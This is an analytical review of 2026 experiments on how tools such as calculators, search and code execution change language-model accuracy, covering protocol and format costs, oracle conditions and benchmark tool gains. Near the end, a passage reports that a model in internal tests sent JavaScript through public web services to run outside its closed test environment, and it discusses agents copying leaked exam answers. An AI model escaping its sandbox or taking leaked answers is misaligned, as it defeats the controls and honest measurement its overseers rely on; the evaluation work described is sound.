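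The identity holds whatever the middle conditions contain, so checking that the terms add up can't detect this problem. Suppose a fairer no-op condition let the model do its own arithmetic, and Qwen3-4B scored 60% instead of 30.64%. The protocol cost would shrink from −54.20 to −24.84, and the tool gain would turn into a loss, from +21.44 to −7.92. Together with the format cost, they would still add up to −33.36. Only the total gap and the format cost don't depend on how the no-op tool works.

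Another experiment with a disabled tool shows that the calling routine alone has little value when the model needs the computation. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), the researchers let two Qwen3 models run code during a long reasoning task, then disabled code execution but kept the history of earlier calls. The models got at most 0.4% of the next steps right, and extra turns did not help.

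A tool can also affect a model's answers when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered first without a tool and then with a related tool that could not answer the question, such as a lookup for astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were hardly affected.

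Paturi and colleagues recovered much of this loss by adding one sentence to the system instructions about what the tool was for. Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 64.4%. The same effect may not occur on GSM8K, because a calculator is relevant to its questions, whereas their tools were irrelevant to the questions they tested. But the no-op condition introduces the tool's description, the ban on mental arithmetic, the call and the empty result together, so the loss attributed to the protocol is the sum of their effects.

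Prompting the agent to write out its working before the first tool call would help show how much of the loss comes from suppressed reasoning, and letting it do mental arithmetic in the no-op condition would help show how much comes from the missing calculator.

### Format cost in other experiments

Several groups have measured how much accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a fixed format without tools. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Asking Qwen3-32B for JSON lowered its accuracy by about seven points on each test. The loss across formats disappeared when the model answered freely and reformatted its answer in a second pass, and nearly disappeared when the model could think before writing the visible answer.

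This does not account for the 12.84 points that Qwen3-32B lost on GSM8K with the function-call format. The no-tool baseline in that experiment also required JSON replies, so its score already includes any general effect of JSON. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the prompt for the function-call format, so it is hard to tell what else changed. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.60 points with it, so the prompt probably still allowed some reasoning.

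Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's stronger reasoning is more vulnerable to a rigid format. Lee and colleagues did not find this with Qwen3, where the 8B model lost slightly more on average than the 32B one. The 0.60 also needs qualifying, because the format lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.2 points on clean questions, but with distractors the model scored about half a point higher in that format than in the baseline.

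Asking for JSON seems to have little effect on accuracy on GSM8K. Fan found changes of no more than four points in either direction for four models, none of them statistically significant. On the hardest MATH problems, the same request lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 36 points, although much of that drop came from answers cut off by the token limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found little loss on GSM8K when the prompt requested JSON. The larger losses came from software that blocks any output that would break the format, ranging from 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B to 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

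Lee and colleagues concluded the opposite, attributing most of the loss to the request and little to the blocking software. Their questions were harder, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a format can help make the output correct.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when asked for a set format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost almost none in tests by Lee and colleagues. Fan suspects that the tests were too easy for these models, and points to Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a drop of seven correct answers out of 133.

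### Why search changed so little on HotpotQA

The baseline apparently saw the HotpotQA passages, which would explain the small gaps there more simply than a calling protocol that does little to reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the HotpotQA prompts, so this is an inference from three things. The baseline gets a score for the evidence it names, and it could hardly name the right sentences without seeing them. The appendix also describes the baseline as receiving the same context as the agent. Finally, when the tools returned nothing, Qwen3-32B still answered 82.07% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 84.87%.

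If the passages were in the prompt, search was unlikely to help or hurt much. The result is therefore weak evidence about search engines that bring in new information. Qwen3-4B is the exception, losing 14 points with the no-op tool and regaining 16 with the working one. It may have treated an empty search result as a lack of evidence. Its answers were also scored by the stricter exact-match rule, so some of the difference could come from their wording.

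Sampling error matters much more on HotpotQA than on GSM8K. The number of answers that only one side got right can be calculated from the published percentages (out of 2,500 answers on GSM8K and 1,785 on HotpotQA), and the paired formula uses that number to give a standard error. Each question appears in five versions, so the table shows a range of standard errors. The lower figure treats the versions as separate questions. The higher one assumes that all five always have the same outcome, which makes the standard error √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

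| Test and model | Only baseline right | Only agent right | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 951 | 117 | −33.4 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 460 | 69 | −15.6 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 408 | 55 | −14.1 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 112 | 68 | −2.5 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 81 | 61 | −1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 90 | 79 | −0.6 | 0.7 to 1.6 |

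The GSM8K gaps are more than seven standard errors from zero even under the cautious assumption. On HotpotQA, the results for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini are compatible with no difference, and the Qwen3-4B gap is between 1.5 and 3.3 standard errors from zero. The claim that the baseline beats the agent is well supported for GSM8K under these prompts, but not for HotpotQA.

### Tracing single errors to a stage

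Averages do not show where individual questions went wrong, so Zhang and colleagues took every question the full agent answered incorrectly and looked for the earliest condition that produced a wrong answer. If that was the baseline, they call the error genuine. Otherwise, they attribute it to the format, the calling protocol or the real tool output, depending on where the first wrong answer appeared.

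On GSM8K, 21% to 30% of the agents' errors were genuine, while the largest share, 45% to 59%, first appeared with the no-op tool. On HotpotQA, 63% to 77% of errors were genuine. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most GSM8K errors come from the protocol and most HotpotQA errors come from the limits of the model.

The method does not fully support the GSM8K half of this conclusion. Suppose the baseline and the function-call format both correctly give 72 for Natalia's clips. The no-op agent answers 48 because it has no working calculator, while the full agent sends 48/2, receives 24 and stops. The method would attribute the full agent's error to the protocol because an error first appears with the no-op agent, but the two mistakes have different causes.

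Some of the attributed errors may also be due to chance. On GSM8K, the prompt format reduced Qwen3-4B's correct answers by a net 15 out of 2,500. Yet the method attributes 137 errors to the format, so at least 122 other answers must have changed from wrong to right at the same stage. Without a repeat of the baseline run, it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the full agent's errors by their visible symptom. Each error gets one label, in a fixed order of priority:

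- Type A, under-computation: the agent made too few successful tool steps to complete the reference calculation.
- Type B, tool-execution error: a call failed or returned invalid output.
- Type C, evidence drift: the agent's evidence-F1 was below 0.5.
- Type D, integration failure: the last tool output was correct, but the answer was wrong.
- Type E, no successful output: no call produced a usable result.
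- Type F, planning mismatch: the agent followed a coherent but wrong plan, although the evidence and the tool were fine.

Type A errors (under-computation) were the most common on GSM8K, making up 58% of Qwen3-4B's errors, 70% of Qwen3-32B's and 51% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Failed calls were rare, so the models could operate the calculator. The high share of type A errors is consistent with agents stopping early or never working out the whole solution. But one call can contain several operations. If the rule counts calls, an agent that sends a complete but wrong expression, such as 48 + 48 × 2, might also be labeled type A, because type A takes precedence over type F.

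Type D errors, in which the calculator returns the right answer but the model still gives a wrong one, are the clearest failure of the calling procedure. They account for 93 of GPT-4.1-mini's 585 errors, while Qwen3-4B made only 11 and Qwen3-32B made 17.

### Capability overlap

The calculator raised accuracy by more than 20 points over a no-op tool but gave no overall benefit. To explain why, Zhang and colleagues took the questions that the full agent solved and the no-op agent failed, and measured the share that the baseline also solved, which they call the capability overlap. On GSM8K this share was lowest for Qwen3-4B, at 89.6%, and reached 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The baseline could therefore already solve nearly all the questions that the calculator helped the agent solve.

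In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state as a general limit that a tool can't improve the result on a question the model already answers perfectly. The tool can still make the result worse. They tested this on GSM-Hard, which replaces the small numbers in GSM8K-style problems with large ones. With a calculator, each model correctly answered some questions it had missed without one. But of the 1,319 questions, Llama-3.2-3B gained only ten correct answers and lost 219 that it had got right without the tool.

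The overlap is less informative than it seems, though, because the baseline solved 85% to 91% of all GSM8K questions. An overlap of around 90% is roughly what one would expect if the calculator had helped with a random selection of questions. The set of questions also depends on the no-op agent and includes those it failed because it could not calculate.

On HotpotQA, the overlap was lower for the larger models, at 67.2% for Qwen3-32B and 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, far below the baseline's general accuracy of 84% and 87%. Tools may therefore have helped with questions that were hard for these models. The evidence is thin, because the baseline missed only 19 and 25 of the answers respectively, and several of these may be versions of the same question.

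Counting the answers gained and lost with the tool does not require the no-op condition. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini with a calculator solved 55 questions that the baseline failed, and failed 408 that the baseline solved. The baseline made only 232 errors, so the calculator had little room to help. Overlap can explain the small gain, but not the 408 lost answers. Suppressed reasoning is a plausible explanation for those losses.

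### The G-STEP gate

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the agent with G-STEP, a method that runs when the model is about to give its final answer. A small neural network uses 120 features, such as the number of calls so far and the wording of the reasoning, to estimate the probability that continuing would be better. If the probability is at least 5%, the program withholds the answer and prompts the model to check its numbers and steps and make at least one more call with a corrected and complete expression.

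They trained the network on half of the questions, using "continue" as the correct choice mainly where the agent had failed and the baseline had succeeded. A variant called +CRITIC also tells the model to reason in words before it calls the calculator again. On the other half of the questions, the effect varied a great deal:

- Qwen3-4B on GSM8K rose from 50.64% to 69.12% with the gate and to 74.88% with +CRITIC, which closed 76% of its gap to the baseline.
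- Qwen3-32B on GSM8K rose from 73.28% to 77.04%, and +CRITIC added another 0.40 points. This closed 23% of the gap.
- GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K closed only 5% of a gap of 13 points.
- On HotpotQA no change was larger than two points. GPT-4.1-mini closed 86% of its gap there, but this amounts to about six answers out of 895.

Qwen3-4B's extra gain from +CRITIC is consistent with the agent's prompt having suppressed useful reasoning. Qwen3-32B hardly benefited, so either the instruction came too late or something else limited its performance.

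It is also unclear how much the neural network contributes. With a threshold of 5%, it may trigger another step in most cases, and the experiment has no control in which the program always triggers one. Putting the same advice in the original prompt might have worked just as well. Even with +CRITIC, Qwen3-4B scored about eight points lower than it did without tools, so removing the calculator would have produced more correct answers to these questions.

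A more radical option is to change the calling format so that models request tools in ordinary language instead of structured calls. In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated an earlier test of this format and confirmed its benefits across 14 models and 8,560 trials.

### Replications and newer models

The four-condition experiment seems to have no direct replication or published reply, although later work such as *MemToC* (2026) cites it. The experiments on forced calls and fixed formats test parts of the explanation with other tasks and prompts.

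All three models came out in April 2025, and Qwen3-4B is small, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current models. Li and colleagues found a weak average gain across their models from tools on mathematical tests, where the agents could run Python code. Tools still help recent models a great deal on problems that need more computation than a model can do in writing. On the combinatorial puzzles of *MathConstraint* (2026), Python raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66.9% to 80.9%.

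## Oracle conditions that supply a correct result or clean evidence

An oracle condition is a test in which the experimenter supplies a correct tool result or clean evidence, to see how much error remains. Suppose a search agent answers 50% of questions correctly, and 90% when someone hands it the right pages. Better search could then add up to about 40 points, and no search engine would fix the last 10. The argument holds only if nothing else changed between the two runs. Experimenters can step in at different points, and each leaves the agent with a different amount of work:

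- With an oracle result, the tool returns a correct output, such as 72 for Natalia's clips. If this is the final answer, the agent only has to report it.
- With oracle evidence, the prompt already contains the passages that support the answer, or no longer contains the distractors around them. The agent still has to work out the answer.
- With a correct page placed among the search results, the agent also has to open the page and read it.

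### Supplying the answer or removing the distractors

Besides the four conditions that split up the tool effect, Zhang and colleagues ran two oracles. In one, the agent called its tools as usual, but the program always returned the reference answer to the whole question, whatever the agent had asked for. In the other, the tools worked normally and the input no longer contained the added distractors. The accuracies, in percent, were:

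| Test and model | No-tool baseline | Full agent | Answer supplied | Distractors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | 52.08 | 89.20 | 52.48 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | 75.76 | 93.40 | 79.72 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | 76.60 | 82.24 | 76.00 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79 | 72.32 | 93.05 | 74.40 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15 | 83.03 | 90.70 | 84.82 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06 | 86.44 | 91.71 | 86.67 |

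Zhang and colleagues conclude that computation is the main bottleneck and that noisy evidence matters much less. The contrast is largest for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where the model gained 37 points when given the correct answer and 0.4 when given clean evidence.

However, a better calculator could not add these 37 points, because the ordinary calculator already evaluated valid expressions correctly. If the agent sends 48/2 and stops, the ordinary calculator returns 24, but the oracle returns the final answer, 72, doing the second step for the agent. If the agent sends the wrong expression, 48 + 48 × 2, the oracle still returns 72, which corrects the agent's plan. The oracle also supplies answers to problems that the model can't solve in any condition, which helps to explain why Qwen3-4B scored higher with this oracle than without tools.

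The HotpotQA results also count against the computation reading. Most of these questions need little or no arithmetic. For the question about Mother Love Bone, for example, the "calculator" returns the name of a band, "Malfunkshun". Qwen3-4B still gained 21 points on HotpotQA when the tool supplied the answer. Its evidence-F1 fell from 45.5% to 37.8%, as expected if the agent took the answer from the tool and paid less attention to the passages.

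Removing the distractors, by contrast, could hardly have helped Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, because they had not hurt the agent. Some of the small differences in the last column are also noise. The original version of each question has no distractors, so the full agent and the clean-evidence agent apparently received the same input there, yet their GSM8K scores on that version differ by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Only Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, which gained four points, seems to have benefited clearly.

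The two oracles differ too much in strength to show which problem is bigger, because one gives the agent the answer and the other removes text that did little harm.

### When the agent has the answer and still gets it wrong

GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24% on GSM8K when a tool supplied the answer and 90.72% with no tool. The difference is about four standard errors, even if one counts the five versions of each question as a single unit and ignores the pairing. The tool already returned the final answer, so this gap comes from the model failing to use the output, and better output can't close it.

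Some of that failure may have been sensible, though. A model that works in steps might ask for 48/2, receive 72, and rightly distrust a calculator that seems broken. GPT-4.1-mini made the most calls on the version with paraphrased evidence, at 2.15 per question, against 1.19 to 1.27 on the others. On that version the supplied answer did not help, with 76.4% correct against 77.2% with the ordinary calculator. Qwen3-32B, which usually made a single call, reached 93.40% overall. The pattern suggests that this oracle penalises step-by-step calculation, but only the transcripts could confirm it.

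Zhang and colleagues also sorted the remaining errors of the two Qwen models. When the answer was supplied, integration failures (a correct last output but a wrong answer) rose from 0.9% to 65.6% of Qwen3-4B's errors on GSM8K, and from 2.8% to 73.9% of Qwen3-32B's. They infer that integration becomes the bottleneck once computation is reliable.

The shift follows largely from the definition. When every tool output is the reference answer, any wrong answer after a call counts as an integration failure unless it is labeled "evidence drift", which takes priority. The counts are more informative than the shares. Out of 2,500 answers, integration failures rose from 11 to about 177 for Qwen3-4B and from 17 to about 122 for Qwen3-32B. These models got 5% to 7% of answers wrong after the tool had returned the correct one.

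Integration failures also occur with ordinary tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to run Python code while reasoning about competition maths. A separate language model checked more than 32,000 cases for conflicts between the studied model's reasoning and the tool's output. Such conflicts appeared in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of errors came from ignoring a correct tool output.

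Xu and colleagues recovered some of this loss without changing the tool. Their software measured the model's confidence in its code as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its most likely tokens. It then prompted the model to accept the output and answer if confidence was above a threshold, or to rethink if it was below. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models.

### Correct results for the exact expression

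An older experiment avoids the problem of a calculator that returns 72 for 48/2. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) asked five models to evaluate 300 expressions such as 9 × (20 + 7). The prompt showed a calculator call with the same expression and either the correct result or a wrong one. The correct tool output was therefore also the final answer, and it never looked absurd.

| Model | Best no-tool prompt (%) | Correct result (%) | Wrong result (%) |
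|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

All five models scored 8 to 23 points higher when given a correct result than when working without a tool. Command-R still got nearly 14% of the expressions wrong, although it only had to copy a number. Because the models did not write the call themselves, these scores measure only how well a model uses a result it already has. They leave out any accuracy lost to the calling protocol and the difficulty of turning a word problem into an expression.

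A high score with an oracle is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that copies any number the tool returns would score perfectly if the tool were always right. GPT-3.5 comes close to this, with 98.7% accuracy when the tool's result was correct and 22.7% when it was wrong. When GPT-3.5 also had to reason step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy on wrong results from 46% to 81%.

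Newer models have the same weakness. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models run code to solve 300 arithmetic problems and altered the numbers the code returned. When the errors were moderate, the agents reported the false value for 33.5% of the problems they could solve without a tool, with rates from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. In another test, the agents adopted the same false outputs much less often when the outputs came from the user or appeared under a "context" heading than when they came from the tool.

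These agents accepted wrong tool outputs, while the maths models that Xu and colleagues studied ignored correct ones. The findings are compatible because the maths models had reasoned at length about hard problems before they received the output, and Xu and colleagues looked for ignored outputs only among wrong answers. Both findings show models relying on a tool too much or too little, but a gold-answer oracle can reveal only the tendency to ignore correct outputs.

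### Putting the documents in the prompt

For search, the nearest equivalent to a perfect tool is a prompt that already contains every supporting document. Chen and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus. With the documents in its prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. When it had to search, it answered 35.42% correctly with the best retriever they tested and 14.58% with BM25, an older method that matches words. Qwen3-32B scored 83.25% with the documents and 10.36% with the best retriever. Even when given the documents, it missed 6% of the questions because they did not fit into its input.

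Annotators reviewed the questions GPT-4.1 got wrong and confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them, so these errors are failures of reading or reasoning. The 58-point gap between its accuracy with the search tool (35.42%) and with the oracle documents (93.49%) is harder to attribute to a single cause. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, which removed the answer from every gold document for 13.5% of the questions. Adding a tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 43.61%. In the oracle condition, the model also received no irrelevant documents and did not have to decide what to search for or when to stop.

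The gap becomes even harder to interpret if the oracle uses another model. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) report that six agents averaged 59.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, while GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it read the supporting documents without tools. They note that the 28-point gain combines the effects of better evidence and a different model. They also give a gain for each agent, from 13.4 points for GLM 5.1 to 49.5 for gpt-oss-120b, but each gain is 87.5% minus the agent's own accuracy, so it can't show which agent would benefit most from better search. The 87.5% score is also not a ceiling, since GPT-4.1 scored higher with the same kind of input, though a different model judged its answers.

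### Placing the gold page first

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested what lies between ordinary search and documents in the prompt. They used BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, 25 for Qwen3.5-35B and 26 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Each agent answered every question with and without its old wrong answer as a hint earlier in the conversation, under four conditions:

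- In unaided search, nothing changed.
- With the gold page placed, a page containing the answer came first in the agent's first search results. The agent saw its title and a preview of 500 characters, and had to open it to read more.
- With a neutral passage, the system message contained text that did not settle the question.
- With the decisive passage, the system message contained the excerpts that did.

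The agents could search freely in all four. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals, cover the runs with and without the hint:

| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page placed, against unaided search | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Decisive passage, against gold page placed | +34.7 (16.3 to 53.2) | +18.0 (0.0 to 36.5) |
| Decisive passage, against unaided search | +57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) | +26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) |
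| Decisive passage, against neutral passage | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) |

Putting the page at the top of the search results produced less than half the gain of putting the passage in the prompt, mainly because the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of these runs. The intervals are wide because there were so few questions, and Nemotron's gain from the top-ranked page could be zero.

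Models given the decisive passage still did not always answer correctly. Qwen3.5 was right in 44 of 50 runs, but Nemotron in only 21 of 52. In 19 of its 51 completed runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned no answer, even when the program withdrew the tools and asked for a final answer.

Pagadala and colleagues gave the same passages to the same models without a search tool, and both models answered 89% correctly. Having search available made almost no difference for Qwen3.5. It seems to have lowered Nemotron's accuracy by about 49 points, but the two set-ups differ in other ways. Without search, the passages were in a user message instead of the system message. On nine of the questions, Nemotron also read the passages in a system message without search, and it got 24 of 36 right, or 30 if correct numbers followed by a unit are accepted. The scorer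 in the search runs also rejected answers in bold type, and accepting them would raise Nemotron's total from 21 to 25 of 52. A large gap remains after both corrections, so the search loop itself probably caused most of the drop.

A correct hint is a kind of oracle result because it puts the right answer into the conversation. In separate runs on 100 questions, Qwen3.5 scored 29% without a hint, 26% with a wrong hint and 46% with a correct one. Nemotron scored 13%, 19% and 34%. Even with a correct hint, both models failed to give the right answer in most runs. The hints were usually worded tentatively, with the assistant calling the answer its best guess and saying it was not sure. When the correct hint came from the user instead, accuracy was 18 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 15 points higher for Nemotron, but the wording also differed. Small differences mean little here, since Qwen3.5 scored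 29% and 25% in two runs of the same test.

A wrong hint can also lower a model's accuracy when it has oracle evidence. In a larger test without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models the same passages in the same order with and without a wrong hint. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2% when the assistant had stated the wrong answer confidently, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on it. Qwen3.5 and Gemma lost at most 3.5 points.

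### What a sound oracle would hold fixed

A sound calculator oracle would return correct intermediate results instead of the final answer. GSM8K makes this possible because its reference solutions mark each calculation. In the problem about Natalia's clips, the oracle could answer the agent's first call with "48/2 = 24" and give 72 only after a second call. The agent would still have to continue, stop at the right point and report the result. The no-tool baseline should get the same two results in its prompt, so that any difference in accuracy is not due to information that only the agent received.

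The agent's prompt should be the same with the ordinary calculator and the oracle. In the GSM8K experiment, the ban on mental arithmetic may have stopped agents from checking the output, so testing both calculators with and without the ban would be useful. A run with a false intermediate result, such as 26 instead of 24, would show whether an agent that does well with the oracle checks outputs or just copies them.

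For search, the same model should receive the same passages in the same type of message, once with search available and once without. A third run would move the passages from the prompt to the searchable collection, where the agent has to find them. Comparing the first two runs shows how much the search loop hurts performance when the evidence is already in the prompt, and the third adds the loss from having to retrieve it. The agent should be able to read equally long excerpts in each run, because a search tool that cuts pages short would make retrieval look harder than it is.

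## When tools supply what the model lacks

A calculator can only slightly improve the accuracy of a model that already solves nine in ten GSM8K problems. Tools can help far more on questions the model usually gets wrong by itself, such as those about events after its training. How much accuracy rises depends on how many wrong answers the tool corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.

### The break-even point

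Suppose the no-tool baseline answers a share a of the questions correctly. Let r be the rescue rate, the share of the baseline's wrong answers that the agent gets right. Let s be the spoil rate, the share of the baseline's right answers that the agent gets wrong. Then:

accuracy gain = (1 − a) × r − a × s

This is the paired difference (b − c)/n again, written with rates. Tools raise accuracy when the questions they rescue outnumber those they spoil, and solving for a gives the condition:

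a < r / (r + s)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, above which a model becomes less accurate when it uses tools. With the calculator on GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini rescued 55 of the baseline's 232 errors (24%) and spoiled 408 of its 2,268 correct answers (18%), which puts the break-even point at about 57%. The baseline's accuracy was 91%, so the agent did worse even though its rescue rate was higher than its spoil rate. If both rates stayed the same on a test where the model got only 30% right without tools, the calculator would add about 11 points. In practice the rates would change, since harder questions are probably harder to rescue.

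The two accuracies alone don't determine r and s, but dividing the gain by the baseline's error rate, 1 − a, gives the net share of the baseline's errors that the tools removed. The rescue rate r is at least this high, because each spoiled answer cancels out one rescued answer.

### Frontier models with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, some with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the questions as difficult even for specialists and impossible to answer quickly by searching the internet. R&D World (2026) collected HLE scores for several models from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials. The table below also includes two other tests from the Fable 5.1 card. Chartography has 100 tasks on unusual charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. ArXivMath has 49 problems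 taken from the abstracts of new mathematics papers.

| Test and model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Net share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | +10.8 | 18 |
| HLE, Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | +8.1 | 16 |
| HLE, Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | +7.9 | 18 |
| HLE, Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | +5.5 | 13 |
| Chartography, Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | +53.4 | 76 |
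| Chartography, Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 | +47.6 | 75 |
| Chartography, Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | +43.6 | 76 |
| ArXivMath, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3 | 93.9 | +2.6 | 29 |

On HLE, the gain from tools shrinks from 10.8 points for GPT-5.5 to 5.5 for Mythos 5, which has the highest score without tools. Much of the gain shrinks because stronger models make fewer errors for tools to correct. The net share of errors removed varies much less, from 13% to 18%.

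Sampling error is too small to explain these gains. With 2,500 questions, treating the two runs as separate samples gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference. Pairing the answers would normally reduce it.

It is harder to tell which tools improved accuracy. In the HLE run with tools, Fable 5.1 could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from within a program. Some questions may have needed a fact and others a calculation. Anthropic gave the model the same one-million-token limit with and without tools, and plots accuracy against cost per task at several levels of reasoning effort, so readers can compare the two configurations at similar cost.

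Token limits have changed between models. According to the online summary *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens in its run with tools, and the software condensed its context every 50,000 tokens. Fable 5.1 could use up to one million tokens, with no condensing. Comparing HLE scores across generations therefore mixes changes in the model with changes in the test conditions.

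Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists only a score with tools, 74.2%, for the model, which was released in November 2026. Under the same heading, Fable 5.1 scored 65.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. Without a matching no-tool score, nobody can tell whether the 8.6-point improvement over Fable 5.1 came from better tool use or from greater knowledge and better reasoning.

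The gains on Chartography are several times larger. The models had an image cropper and a container, an isolated computing environment that held the image file and standard software libraries. With these tools, a model can enlarge part of a chart and measure it instead of estimating a value by eye. Tools removed about three quarters of the errors for all three models. Their scores ranged from 29.6% to 42.6% without tools, but were within about three points of one another with them. With only 100 tasks, the standard error is around six points, far smaller than any of the gains.

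Even this advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic reports that, without tools, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography, Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. Tools could add at most 26.6 points to Fable 5.2's score, half of what they added to Opus 5's in the summer. The same Anthropic page gives Fable 5.1 a no-tool score of 44.8%, two points above the figure in its system card, so small differences on this test mean little.

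Tools helped much less on ArXivMath. Anthropic ran each of the 49 problems four times, and tools raised the score by 2.6 points, or five more correct answers out of 196. Mythos 5.1 made only 17 errors without tools, which left little room for improvement. Its training data may also have included some of the abstracts, which date from June 2026, the month of its knowledge cutoff.

### Keeping the answers out of the search results

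People discuss HLE questions online, and an agent with a search engine could copy an answer from one of these discussions. That answer would count towards the tool gain even though the agent had done no research of its own. To prevent this, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE, both in the search results and in the tool that opens pages. Claude Opus 5 then reads every transcript and flags any in which the model seems to have taken an answer from a source about the exam, and confirmed cases count as wrong.

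The tool that opens pages is also restricted to web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results or links on a page the model has opened. Anthropic introduced this rule for security after finding in internal tests that a model free to write its own addresses could send JavaScript through public web services, run it outside the closed test environment and make arbitrary web requests. The rule also stops a model from going directly to an exam page whose address it remembers, so it probably prevents some leaks.

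These precautions can bias the measured gain in either direction. A leak that gets past both the blocklist and the reviewing model makes tools look better than they are. Marking a flagged answer wrong understates the gain if the model would have solved the question without the leak. The blocklist may also hide pages with legitimate information on the subject.

A blocklist doesn't remove answers that a model learned during training. These answers raise the no-tool score and leave fewer questions where tools can help, so they usually understate the gain from tools. Running a search test without the search tool gives a first indication of the problem. If a model still answers many questions that were supposed to require browsing, it either knows the underlying facts or has seen the questions.

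### Answering BrowseComp from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies this check to four tests designed for agents: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE, and GAIA, which tests general problem-solving with tools. The researchers ran six recent models on each, first with tools and then closed-book. They scored the answers by pass@4, which counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

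Closed-book pass@4 averaged 38.9% over the 24 combinations of model and test, and was never below 20.4%. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on the Chinese version, and Seed 2.0 reached 50.2% on HLE. With four attempts, models can evidently answer many of these questions without searching.

If a model solves 44.5% of the questions at least once in four attempts, its average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 11.1% (one success on each of those questions) to 44.5% (four successes on each). So the 44.5% does not mean that memory would account for that share of a single-attempt score. The right comparison is with MiniMax's pass@4 on BrowseComp with search, 73.0%, not its average score with search, 60.4%.

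Search still helped every model on BrowseComp, but by very different amounts. MiniMax gained 28.5 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 from a starting score of 20.4%. The prompts and settings probably exaggerate this contrast. The researchers switched off DeepSeek's extended reasoning in the closed-book run, whereas several other models could reason at length before answering, so DeepSeek's gain may come partly from reasoning as well as search.

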